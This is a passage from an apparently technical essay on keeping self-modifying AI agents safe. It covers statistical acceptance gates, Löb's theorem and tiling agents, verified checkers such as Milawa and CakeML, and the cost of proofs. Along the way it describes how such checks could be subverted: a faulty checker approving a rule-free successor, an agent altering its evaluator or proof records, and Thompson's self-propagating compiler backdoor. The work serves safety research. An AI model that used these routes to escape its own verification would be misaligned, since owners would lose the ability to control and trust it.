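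During the main run, when the agents had mastered practice problems, the runtime replaced them with new and often harder ones. In a second run with fixed practice problems, the best tested agent reached only 32.0%. The comparison is weak evidence for changing the problems, since there was only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the main run and two from the second, which gave the main run more chances of a high score.

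Lean checks proofs of the theorems, but no one proves anything about the code of a new version. The version only has to pass basic tests that it runs, and its score then determines how often it becomes a parent. Even so, one invariant should hold across all versions, namely that every theorem recorded as solved has a proof that Lean accepts. The runtime treats the whole workspace as a source of arbitrary text, just as the proofs about the example agent's harness treat the model. Li and colleagues argue for the invariant from the runtime's design and do not prove it formally, so a flaw in the process isolation could still break it.

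This arrangement requires answers that a machine can check. Lean can check a proof of a theorem, but nothing comparable can confirm that a laptop is good or a summary is helpful.

### The two-gate rule

Where no formal judge exists, statistics can at least limit how often an acceptance check mistakes luck for improvement. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study agents that change how they learn to make predictions. Let R(h) be the true error rate of a predictor h on new examples, and R̂(h) its error rate on a validation set, a collection of examples kept apart from training. A change from h_old to h_new must pass two gates:

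1. R̂(h_new) ≤ R̂(h_old) − (2ε + τ).
2. h_new belongs to a family of predictors, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can fit whatever their labels are. If a family has capacity 1,000, there are 1,000 examples for which some member will match even random labels, so a perfect fit to those examples doesn't show that the predictor has learned anything.

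The number ε is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ_V, the true and measured error rates differ by at most ε for every member of the family at once. It grows roughly as √((K + log(1/δ_V))/n), where n is the size of the validation set. The theorem's first part then takes one line:

R(h_new) ≤ R̂(h_new) + ε ≤ R̂(h_old) − ε − τ ≤ R(h_old) − τ

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error rate by at least τ. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, so a change must lower the measured error rate by at least 5 points. If the measured rate falls from 30% to 25%, the true rate was at least 28% before the change and is at most 27% after it.

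The second part of the theorem is that the final predictor comes within about √((K + log(1/δ))/m) of the best one in the family, for m training examples and ignoring logarithmic factors. Both parts hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ_V − δ, however many changes the agent makes. The number of accepted changes is still limited. For example, if the true error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10%, and each accepted change lowers the rate by at least 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

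The capacity gate is essential because measured error rates are less reliable for a richer family. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the families it can reach share an upper limit on capacity. In one of their simulations, an agent that kept enlarging its family ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule.

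The theorem makes several assumptions:

- All examples come independently from one source that never changes.
- The validation examples are independent of the training examples.
- Someone fixes the family, K, ε and τ before looking at the validation set. The agent can then reuse the same set for every change.
- Any practical measure of capacity, such as a count of parameters, is at least as large as the true capacity.
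- The agent changes only one aspect of its design at a time, and its training finds a predictor that fits the training data about as well as any in the family.

These assumptions are hard to meet when an agent edits its own harness. Xu's harness grew to 524 lines. At 40 characters per line, that is about 168,000 bits, so there are up to 2^168,000 possible programs of that length. The simplest bound covering them all would require about 23 million validation tasks to keep ε at 5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the size of an agent's tool library instead, but they acknowledge that finding a valid capacity measure for such combinations is an open problem.

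### Spreading the risk over many rewrites

Another approach tests each candidate on new samples, so it doesn't need to limit the family of programs. But the risk of accepting at least one useless rewrite grows with the number of tests. If each of 100 useless rewrites independently has a 1% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets one error budget, δ, for the whole series of tests. The k-th test may wrongly accept a rewrite with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the first three tests are allowed 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total over all tests never exceeds 5%. So with probability at least 95%, every rewrite the agent ever accepts is a real improvement in its average score. This is the closest statistical counterpart to the induction over versions, and it has similar premises. The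 scoring method must stay the same, and the agent must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

Later tests need more evidence because they are allowed a smaller chance of error. By the formula for the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 8,100 samples are enough for an 80% chance of recognising a 5-point improvement on the first attempt, and about 18,200 are enough on the hundredth.

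Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept a weaker guarantee so that fewer good rewrites are rejected. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted rewrites that are worse by at least a chosen tolerance. In tests with two models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the rewrites accepted by a simple rule that picks the higher score were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The guarantee assumes that reusing validation tasks inflates the scores by no more than an amount the user must choose.

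Limiting the share of bad rewrites makes sense for performance, where good rewrites can make up for a few bad ones. It makes less sense for a safety property, because one version that publishes the owner's password does damage that later versions can't repair. Small losses can also accumulate. With a tolerance of just under 1 point per rewrite, twenty accepted rewrites could leave the agent almost 20 points worse.

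### A statistical guarantee compared with a proof

The two-gate theorem is proved mathematically, but it is a statement about averages. An agent with an average error rate of 0.1% could still fail every time a particular phrase appears, if the phrase is rare in the validation set. An invariant holds for every input, including those containing that phrase. It also holds when the agent moves on to a new kind of task, whereas the statistical guarantee applies only to examples from the original source. The advantage of the statistical check is that it can show that a rewrite probably helps.

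*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares classifiers with verifiers over a long series of rewrites. A classifier here is any rule that sorts rewrites into safe and unsafe by measured features, where some safe and unsafe rewrites look alike on those features. To keep the total risk finite, a classifier has to become stricter over time, so it also rejects more and more safe rewrites. In one calculation with a million rewrites and a total risk budget of 1, a classifier could accept at most about 87 safe rewrites, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe one.

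That difference depends on how much the safe and unsafe rewrites overlap, and it assumes a verifier that can prove half of the safe ones safe. A classifier can reduce the overlap by running more tests on each rewrite, as Wu and colleagues' method does. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that classifiers failed in all 18 configurations tested. This supports the theory for those configurations, but the theory's two conditions concern an endless series of rewrites, which no experiment can run.

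## When the proof checker itself is replaced

The induction over versions assumed that the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. An agent may still have good reasons to change its checker. The checker may be slow, have a bug, or accept only tiny proof steps, which makes proofs enormous.

A faulty checker undermines every later guarantee, because it decides which rewrites take effect, including its own next replacement. If the example agent's new checker had a bug like the one in BCF's, it could accept a replacement checker with no rules. Fixing the bug later doesn't correct the rewrites that have already passed.

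### A fault that the source code does not show

The classic example of a fault that survives replacement is a compiler that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and it is itself a program that an earlier compiler translated. Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, retells the attack in four steps. With a login program as the target, they are:

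1. The attacker edits the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password to its machine code.
2. The attacker adds a second edit, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both edits into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code and installs the new compiler everywhere.
4. The attacker removes both edits from the source code.

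Anyone who now compiles the compiler's clean source code with the installed compiler gets another infected compiler, which will infect the next one. The login program's source code is also clean, so only someone who studies the machine code can find the fault.

An agent that builds its own successors can have the same problem. Reading the newest version's source code isn't enough if an older version produced the program that runs. The owner would have to trace the whole history or prove something about the machine code.

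### Löb's theorem

One safeguard is to let the agent replace its checker only after proving that the new one is sound. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits which checkers the agent can prove sound.

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Write □φ for the statement "T has a proof of φ". This is a statement about strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so T can express it. Löb's theorem is:

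If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove this formula only when it can also prove φ, so T cannot prove the formula for every φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T′ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom.
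2. In T′, φ is false, so □φ must be false too. T′ therefore proves that T has no proof of φ.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, then T could prove φ by contradiction. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it concludes from step 2 that T′ is consistent.
4. T′ has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
5. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proves this claim about itself also proves that 0 = 1.

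### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this theorem gets in the way of a natural design for a self-modifying agent. Suppose version 1 performs an action b only if T proves Safe(b). It is considering a version 2 that follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. Version 1 can't go through version 2's future actions one by one, since version 2 is useful precisely because it will find actions that version 1 hasn't thought of. It needs a general argument:

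1. Version 2 performs b only if □Safe(b).
2. For every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So everything that version 2 does is safe.

Version 1 can prove the first line by examining version 2's code. But if T proved the second line, by Löb's theorem it would also prove Safe(b) for every action b, including "spend 11 euros" when the limit is 10. T can presumably prove that this action is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

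Version 1 therefore has to reject version 2, even though both use the same theory in the same way. It would also have to reject an exact copy of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that even before the change, the agent couldn't affirm that its own reasoning was sound. This didn't matter then, because version 1 acted on its proofs without having to prove that acting on them was wise.

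A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the extra axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A version that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. The version that uses T₀ can't approve a successor this way, because the sequence has no weaker theory. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but each version can still prove less than the one before it.

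The difficulty also affects agents that don't rewrite code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent for the same reason when the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

### Ways round the obstacle

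Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descending chain. In one, the sequence of theories never ends. Each theory Tₙ contains the axiom that the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is sound unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n does not encode such a proof, so an agent using Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. No theory in the sequence can prove this for all n at once, which keeps the sequence consistent as long as set theory is consistent.

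Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions uses an unspecified number κ. If the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude only that the statement is true of κ − 1. This is enough if κ is the number of steps for which the agent must stay safe, because a successor has one fewer step to cover. They thought these methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and they left open how a self-modifying agent should reason with probabilities.

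*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. An owner who wants a guarantee for every input would still need a proof. Limiting the agent to short proofs isn't a general solution, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to provers with limited time and memory.

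### Counting the updates

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) develops the idea of an unspecified number into something a proof assistant can use. The work was done in HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic (HOL). It uses a description of HOL inside HOL4, so there are two copies of the logic, an inner one that the proofs are about and an outer one in which they are carried out.

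The basic result is that if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true in the outer logic. HOL can't prove this about itself, so the outer logic needs an extra assumption, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones, such as collecting all the subsets of a set, never reach it. Set theorists commonly study such cardinals, although the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that one exists. If one exists, it provides a collection of sets in which everything the inner logic proves is true.

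If the outer logic assumes one cardinal, it can rely on proofs in the inner logic only once, because those proofs can't use the same assumption. If it assumes t + 1 cardinals, each larger than the one before, it can rely on inner proofs that assume t of them.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The first version, v₀, installs a new version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

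for all t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Their theorem is that if such a proof exists, then

for all t, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The owner can now prove that v₀ itself meets the condition it imposes on its successors:

1. For zero updates, the owner verifies v₀'s own code, apart from the part that replaces it. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. For t + 1 updates, assume L(t + 1). Any version v that v₀ installs has the required proof, so the theorem gives Safe(t, v). Since v₀ behaves safely until the switch, and v for t further updates, Safe(t + 1, v₀) is true.

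So L(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for all t, which is what v₀ requires of a new version. A successor can therefore keep the same replacement mechanism, or use a different one and prove the same statement about it, without the theories getting weaker with each rewrite. Each update uses up one cardinal and reduces the number of updates left to cover by one.

The owner still has to assume L(t) for every t, which follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. Many set theorists would accept that such a cardinal exists, but this is an oddly strong assumption to need for a proof that an operating system won't overwrite a file.

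Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proof of these theorems with about 1,800 lines of code. They left building a self-modifying system to future work.

They also describe a much simpler arrangement that needs no hierarchy of cardinals. The system accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety and a separate check confirms that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged or has been removed. Someone then needs to establish just once that this checker is sound and that its logic proves only true statements. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

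### How Milawa replaces its checker

The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis described in a 2009 dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, does replace its proof checker, ten times in a row, and needs no large cardinals. Its first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most basic steps of logic. Suppose a proof has reached "A or B" and needs "B or A". At Level 1 this takes two more steps:

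1. A ∨ B (already proved)
2. ¬A ∨ A (a basic rule)
3. B ∨ A (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule that A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C together give B ∨ C)

Level 2 accepts the move from line 1 to line 3 as a single step. Such shortcuts matter because longer proofs need millions of basic steps. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives the example of a simple lemma, that any element of a list is smaller than the list, whose proof takes up 4.7 million linked pairs of data.

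A user who wants to install a new checker first has to prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. Leaving out some bookkeeping, it is:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts and that proves the same formula as x.

The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim. The command `switch` then puts the new checker in charge.

To prove the fidelity claim for Level 2, Davis wrote a function that expands each shortcut into Level 1 steps. For the shortcut above, it takes a proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3. Davis then proved that, for every suitable input, the function's output is a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. When Milawa later uses Level 2, it never has to run this function because, as Moore explains in *Milawa*, Davis has proved that the long Level 1 proof exists.

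The last checker, Level 11, is a complete theorem prover that can apply a series of search methods as one step. *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) gives its size as about 100,000 lines, compared with 800 for the Level 1 checker. The proofs that lead from one to the other contain 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes. Davis had hoped to verify the whole prover with Level 1 proofs, but those proofs became overwhelmingly large, so each new level adds just enough shortcuts to make the next level's fidelity proof manageable.

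### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

Write □₁φ for "Level 1 can prove φ" and □₂φ for "Level 2 can prove φ". The fidelity claim is:

□₂φ → □₁φ.

Soundness would be □₁φ → φ. Löb's theorem limits when Level 1 can prove a formula of that kind, but the fidelity claim has a second "provable" on the right instead of φ. The fidelity claim is about which strings of symbols exist, and one proves it by showing how to convert one string into another.

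If φ is "0 = 1", for example, soundness would mean that Level 1 never proves a contradiction. If Level 1 is consistent, it can't prove this about itself. Fidelity means only that if Level 2 proves a contradiction, Level 1 can prove one too, which could be true even if both were inconsistent.

Milawa can use its checkers without proving them sound. When the current checker accepts a proof of φ, the program adds φ to its list of theorems without having to derive "φ is true" from "φ is provable" inside its own logic. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example runs into a problem because its acceptance rule requires that derivation.

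Someone has to justify the assumption that Level 1 is sound from outside the system. If Level 1 proves only true statements, then the fidelity claim for Level 2 is true, so Level 2 proves only what Level 1 could. The fidelity claim for Level 3 has a Level 2 proof, so it also has a Level 1 proof and is true. The same reasoning applies to each level up to Level 11.

Milawa's higher levels can't prove any theorem that Level 1 can't. By replacing its checker, Milawa can find and check proofs faster, but it can't adopt a new axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could support a prover that accepts a new checker if everything the new checker proves is true, even if the old checker couldn't prove the same theorems.

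### What Milawa leaves to trust

Davis kept Level 1 simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Myreen and Davis went further and proved it sound in HOL4 in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, the conference paper that preceded the journal article. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Milawa's logic is considerably weaker than HOL.

The proof that Milawa is sound has three parts: its logic is sound, the program's kernel follows that logic, and the system that runs the kernel executes it correctly. The kernel consists of the Level 1 checker and the code that handles commands, including `switch`. The third part covers a system for running Lisp, the kernel's language, that was written and verified for this project with 8,200 lines of machine code. Together, the three parts prove that whatever commands a user enters, Milawa's machine code either prints only true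 theorems or stops with an error message.

A program that always stops with an error message would also satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all its checker replacements to confirm that it doesn't always stop this way.

The proof revealed two small mistakes in the kernel, neither of which seems to let anyone prove a false statement. Both were visible in the text of the dissertation, but many careful readers had missed them. This is a good argument against relying on inspection alone, even for a very short checker.

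The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program with the same name, so the switch also depends on the two matching. If they differed, a valid proof about the function could lead Milawa to install an unsafe program. The kernel prevents a mismatch by creating both from the same definition and blocking users from redefining its own functions.

Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt. HOL4, or the software and hardware it runs on, might contain a bug. Their model of the processor might be wrong. Milawa also relies on the operating system to protect it from other programs, and on 200 lines of unverified C to allocate memory before the verified code starts.

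### A compiler that compiles itself

CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, which Kumar (2016) describes in a dissertation together with a verified core for a HOL theorem prover. The CakeML compiler can compile itself, and HOL4 can prove that the result is correct. This takes three steps:

1. The developers write the compiler as a function `compile` in HOL4's logic, and prove that for every program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves like p.
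2. A tool translates this function into a CakeML program s, and produces a proof that s computes `compile`.
3. HOL4 works out compile(s) by steps of logic. This gives a theorem of the form compile(s) = b, where b is a particular list of bytes.

The first step shows that b behaves like s, and the second shows that s computes `compile`, so the bytes b are a correct compiler in machine code.

Thompson's trick needs an infected compiler to translate the new one. Here no existing CakeML compiler produces b, so none can infect it. HOL4 does run on software that an ordinary compiler translated, and a fault there could in principle make it accept a false theorem. But the fault would have to be triggered by this proof and corrupt it without causing an error elsewhere, and a second proof checker built with different tools could expose it.

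The CakeML developers have also extended a verified checker, the theorem prover Candle, which runs on CakeML. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023, listed in CakeML's *Publications*) added a fast way of doing calculations to Candle's core and updated its soundness proof to cover the addition. They did this proof in HOL4 instead of using the old version of Candle to verify the new one, as Milawa does with its levels.

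### Chlipala's proposed test problem

Chlipala proposes a self-improving compiler as a test problem for AI safety research. Compilers already take part in their own improvement, and it is unusually clear what a correct one has to do. The proposed compiler must be able to compile itself, use large amounts of parallel computing to search for better code, and come with a proof that it is correct and meets any other requirements that turn out to matter. Chlipala names CakeML as probably the most prominent verified compiler that can compile itself. CompCert can't, because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's language.

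The safety argument is an induction. Let C₀ be the first compiler, with a proof that for every program p, C₀(p) behaves like p. When C₀ compiles the compiler's own source code s, the result C₁ = C₀(s) behaves like s, so C₁ is also a correct compiler. C₂ = C₁(s) is correct for the same reason, and so on for any number of rounds. Only C₀ needs a difficult proof about programming languages, because every later round applies the same theorem.

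When a compiler that preserves behaviour compiles its own source code, s, its successor may be faster or smaller but still computes what s computes. If s searches for better code until a time limit, a faster successor can try more possibilities and so could find better code than its predecessor. If someone adds a new optimisation to s, the old theorem does not cover the new source code, which needs its own proof.

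One reader of the proposal pointed to a smaller exercise in which language models write a verified compiler. Chlipala replied that several days per compiler is far too slow, and that he expects methods combining machine learning with logic to do much better than current coding agents.

Another reader objected that safe self-improvement has to solve both Thompson's problem and Löb's obstacle. This reader hoped to build on Dan Willard's self-justifying systems, which prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out because these systems are too weak to prove some basic facts of arithmetic, such as that any two numbers have a product.

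Chlipala proposed choosing one formal system at the start and never changing it. Every later version of the agent then comes with a proof in that system, or with a proof that such a proof exists, so no version has to show that a new system is consistent. Milawa uses the second kind of proof to replace its checkers, so Chlipala's rule fixes the logic but not necessarily the program that checks the proofs.

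This seems a good answer to the objection about Löb's theorem, but it doesn't ensure that the theorem about the compiler covers everything its users care about. Chlipala warns separately that a correct compiler could still leak secrets.

### When the obstacle matters in practice

Whether Löb's theorem blocks a rewrite depends on what the agent has to prove about the new checker:

| Change | What the agent has to prove | Does Löb's theorem block it? |
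|---|---|---|
| The checker stays outside the agent and never changes | The rewrite preserves the invariant | No |
| A faster checker for the same logic | Everything the new checker accepts has a proof in the old one | No |
| Removing a faulty rule | The same, which is easy because the new checker accepts less | No |
| A checker with a new axiom that the old logic can't prove | The new axiom is true | The old logic can't prove it, so someone has to accept it from outside |
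| Any checker, if the agent can prove the whole successor safe | Whatever the successor proves is true | Yes, unless the agent has stronger assumptions, such as Fallenstein and Kumar's |

The approach in the first row is enough for the example agent. Its loader can use Lean as a fixed checker that no rewrite may change, as the trusted runtime of Li and colleagues does. The owner relies on Lean's soundness, and the agent never has to prove it. If checking becomes too slow, the approach in the second row could speed it up.

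The main objection to a fixed logic is that the agent can never improve it. This would matter for an agent that did research on the foundations of mathematics and had to act on its results, but it matters much less for acceptance checks. Showing that a total never exceeds 10 euros takes little more than arithmetic and induction, and Lean's logic is far stronger than that. An owner who wants to add an axiom can do so, just as people chose Lean's present axioms without a proof that they are consistent.

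It is less clear how often an agent will need a faster checker. In a 1995 review cited by Fallenstein and Kumar, John Harrison looked at many proposals for speeding up theorem provers by proving their shortcuts correct. He found that this sometimes saved a lot of time, but found no evidence that it had ever made an otherwise impractical proof possible. Milawa has since provided a fairly good counterexample, at least for a checker whose basic steps are very small.

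For most agents, ordinary programming mistakes in the checker are a more pressing danger than Löb's theorem. BCF's faulty multiplication rule was such a mistake, and a more sophisticated logic would not have prevented it. An owner who keeps the checker unchanged can have it verified once, as Cai and colleagues did with Keel, and can repair it from outside if someone still finds a bug. The owner should then recheck the proofs of all the rewrites the faulty version accepted.

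## What proofs cost, and how the cost grows with every rewrite

If every rewrite needs a proof, someone has to produce all those proofs, and for a long time few projects had the resources for even one. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. For the compiler CompCert, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one.

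*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) also reports how much work it took to change the kernel after proving it correct. Small optimisations that didn't affect its visible behaviour took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. A new system call that ran a short series of existing calls took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to add and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove.

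The change that needed the most proof work for its size added a new kind of permission, which lets a program answer one request and then disappears. It affected less than 5% of the code, but the new proofs took about a person-year. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under strict conditions, and many proofs relied on this. The developers now had to prove that those conditions held in many new places, and in some places they didn't.

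The proof work an edit requires therefore depends less on the edit's size than on how many other proofs relied on what it changed.

### One new proof or many

A rewrite that still meets its module's specification needs one new proof, and the proofs about all the other modules remain valid. Reusing those proofs is called incremental verification.

The specification can even change somewhat without affecting the modules that call the rewritten one. If the precondition changes from P to P′ and the postcondition from Q to Q′, the callers' proofs survive as long as

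P implies P′, and Q′ implies Q.

The new version then accepts every input the callers already send and guarantees at least as much as before. For instance, the example agent's file tool used to guarantee that it writes only inside `/work`. If the new version also guarantees that it never writes to `total.txt`, the new guarantee implies the old one. But if it may also write to `/tmp`, the new guarantee doesn't imply the old one, and someone has to reconsider every proof that used the old guarantee.

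Adding an invariant for the whole agent takes more work, because every module that could violate it needs a proof that it doesn't. Part of the work in seL4's larger changes was proving that the old code also preserved the invariants introduced by new features.

To find which proofs a rewrite breaks, the loader can recompute every module's verification conditions and check the old proofs against them, since checking is fast. Any proof that fails needs replacing. In a large agent, the loader can save time by storing a fingerprint of each module's code and the specifications it relies on, then skipping modules whose fingerprint hasn't changed. The agent must not be able to alter these records, or it could mark an unproved module as proved.

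### An agent with 50 modules

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this saves. An agent has 50 modules and makes 20 rewrites a day. Each module's specification is used in the proofs of six other modules, and each proof costs 2 euros in computing. One rewrite in ten changes a specification in a way that affects the callers.

The first set of proofs costs 100 euros. Proving everything again after each rewrite would take 1,000 proofs a day and cost 2,000 euros. With incremental verification, the day's 18 ordinary rewrites need one proof each, and the two that change a specification need seven each. That makes 32 proofs, or 64 euros a day.

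In general, if q is the share of rewrites that change a specification and d is the number of modules that rely on it, the average number of proofs per rewrite is

1 + qd.

In this example, the formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. It doesn't include the total number of modules, so the cost per rewrite need not grow with the agent. Suppose the agent also adds one module a day. After 100 days it has 150 modules, and proving everything again after each rewrite would cost 6,000 euros a day. The incremental cost would still be 64 euros, plus 2 for the day's new module.

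This only works if d stays small. If all the other modules rely on the spending counter, for example, a change to its specification requires 50 proofs now and 150 later. An owner can limit the proof work by giving the modules that many others rely on simple specifications that rarely need to change.

Proofs also take time. If each one takes half an hour, an agent that makes 20 rewrites a day, one after another, spends ten hours waiting, however many computers are available. A changed specification doesn't add to the wait, because the seven proofs can run in parallel, but they all have to succeed before the rewrite can take effect. If one fails, the agent has to give up the rewrite or also change the module whose proof failed, which may affect that module's callers.

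### Language models as proof writers

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would completely change these economics, since a proof checker catches their mistakes.

VeruSAGE, a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is an early measure of how well this works. Its 849 proof tasks come from eight Rust systems that people had already verified. The best combination of model and agent completed just over 80% of the tasks. That rate would be good enough for an agent that can drop a rewrite when no proof is found, but less useful when a changed specification needs seven proofs. If each proof had an independent 80% chance, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would be 93%.

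In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published proofs on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by running code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each OSS-Fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size.

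The theorems cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem guarantees that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so random testing can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Because the proofs used existing tests, nobody had to write a specification for each library. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

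The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, writing 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, since proofs about machine code are long-winded, and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4; for example, a library that read every number in a file as zero could satisfy Anthropic's theorems.

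The theorems are about a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with the libraries linked to musl, a small version of the C standard library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, a larger version. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap. After about six weeks' work, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc.

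Before reaching its own code, a plain C program using the C library glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one using musl, another C library, on RISC-V. One of the functions called during this startup compares two pieces of text. In musl, this function takes 14 instructions, including four branches. The version glibc uses on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

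The x86 theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but restricts what it may output before then. It also assumes the processor in Zellic's test machine, because glibc chooses different code on different processors. A proof of this kind could therefore no longer apply after an agent moves to a new computer, even if its code is unchanged.

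*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved much more demanding properties of much less code. The system, developed at Google DeepMind, verified the library behind the messaging app Signal, also at the level of machine code. One agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel accepts them as proofs of the approved specification. The theorems include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes secret again some time after a break-in).

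EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that these proofs cover a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

Line counts are only a rough measure of effort. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the same project at "over three million lines". *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for Anthropic's project, more than five times the number in Smith's headline.

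Verifying machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base, but more changes then count as rewrites. A new version of the compiler may produce different instructions for every function, even if the source code is the same. In a program with fixed addresses, such as Zellic's, adding one instruction to a function can also move everything stored after it. Proofs that treat the starting address as a variable, as Appel's did, can handle code that moves, but not code whose instructions change. For an agent that rewrites itself 20 times a day, it may take less work to verify the source code and use a verified compiler.

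### Proofs that break

Many rewrites leave a property true but make its old proof useless. Take the purchasing loop from the first section, and suppose the agent rewrites it to keep track of the money left instead of the money spent:

```
left := limit;
while price ≤ left do
    left := left - price
```

The old invariant was spent ≤ limit, and the new program has no variable `spent`. But the two versions are related by spent = limit − left. Substituting this into the old invariant gives limit − left ≤ limit, which simplifies to 0 ≤ left. This is a suitable invariant for the new loop:

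1. It holds at the start, because 0 ≤ limit.
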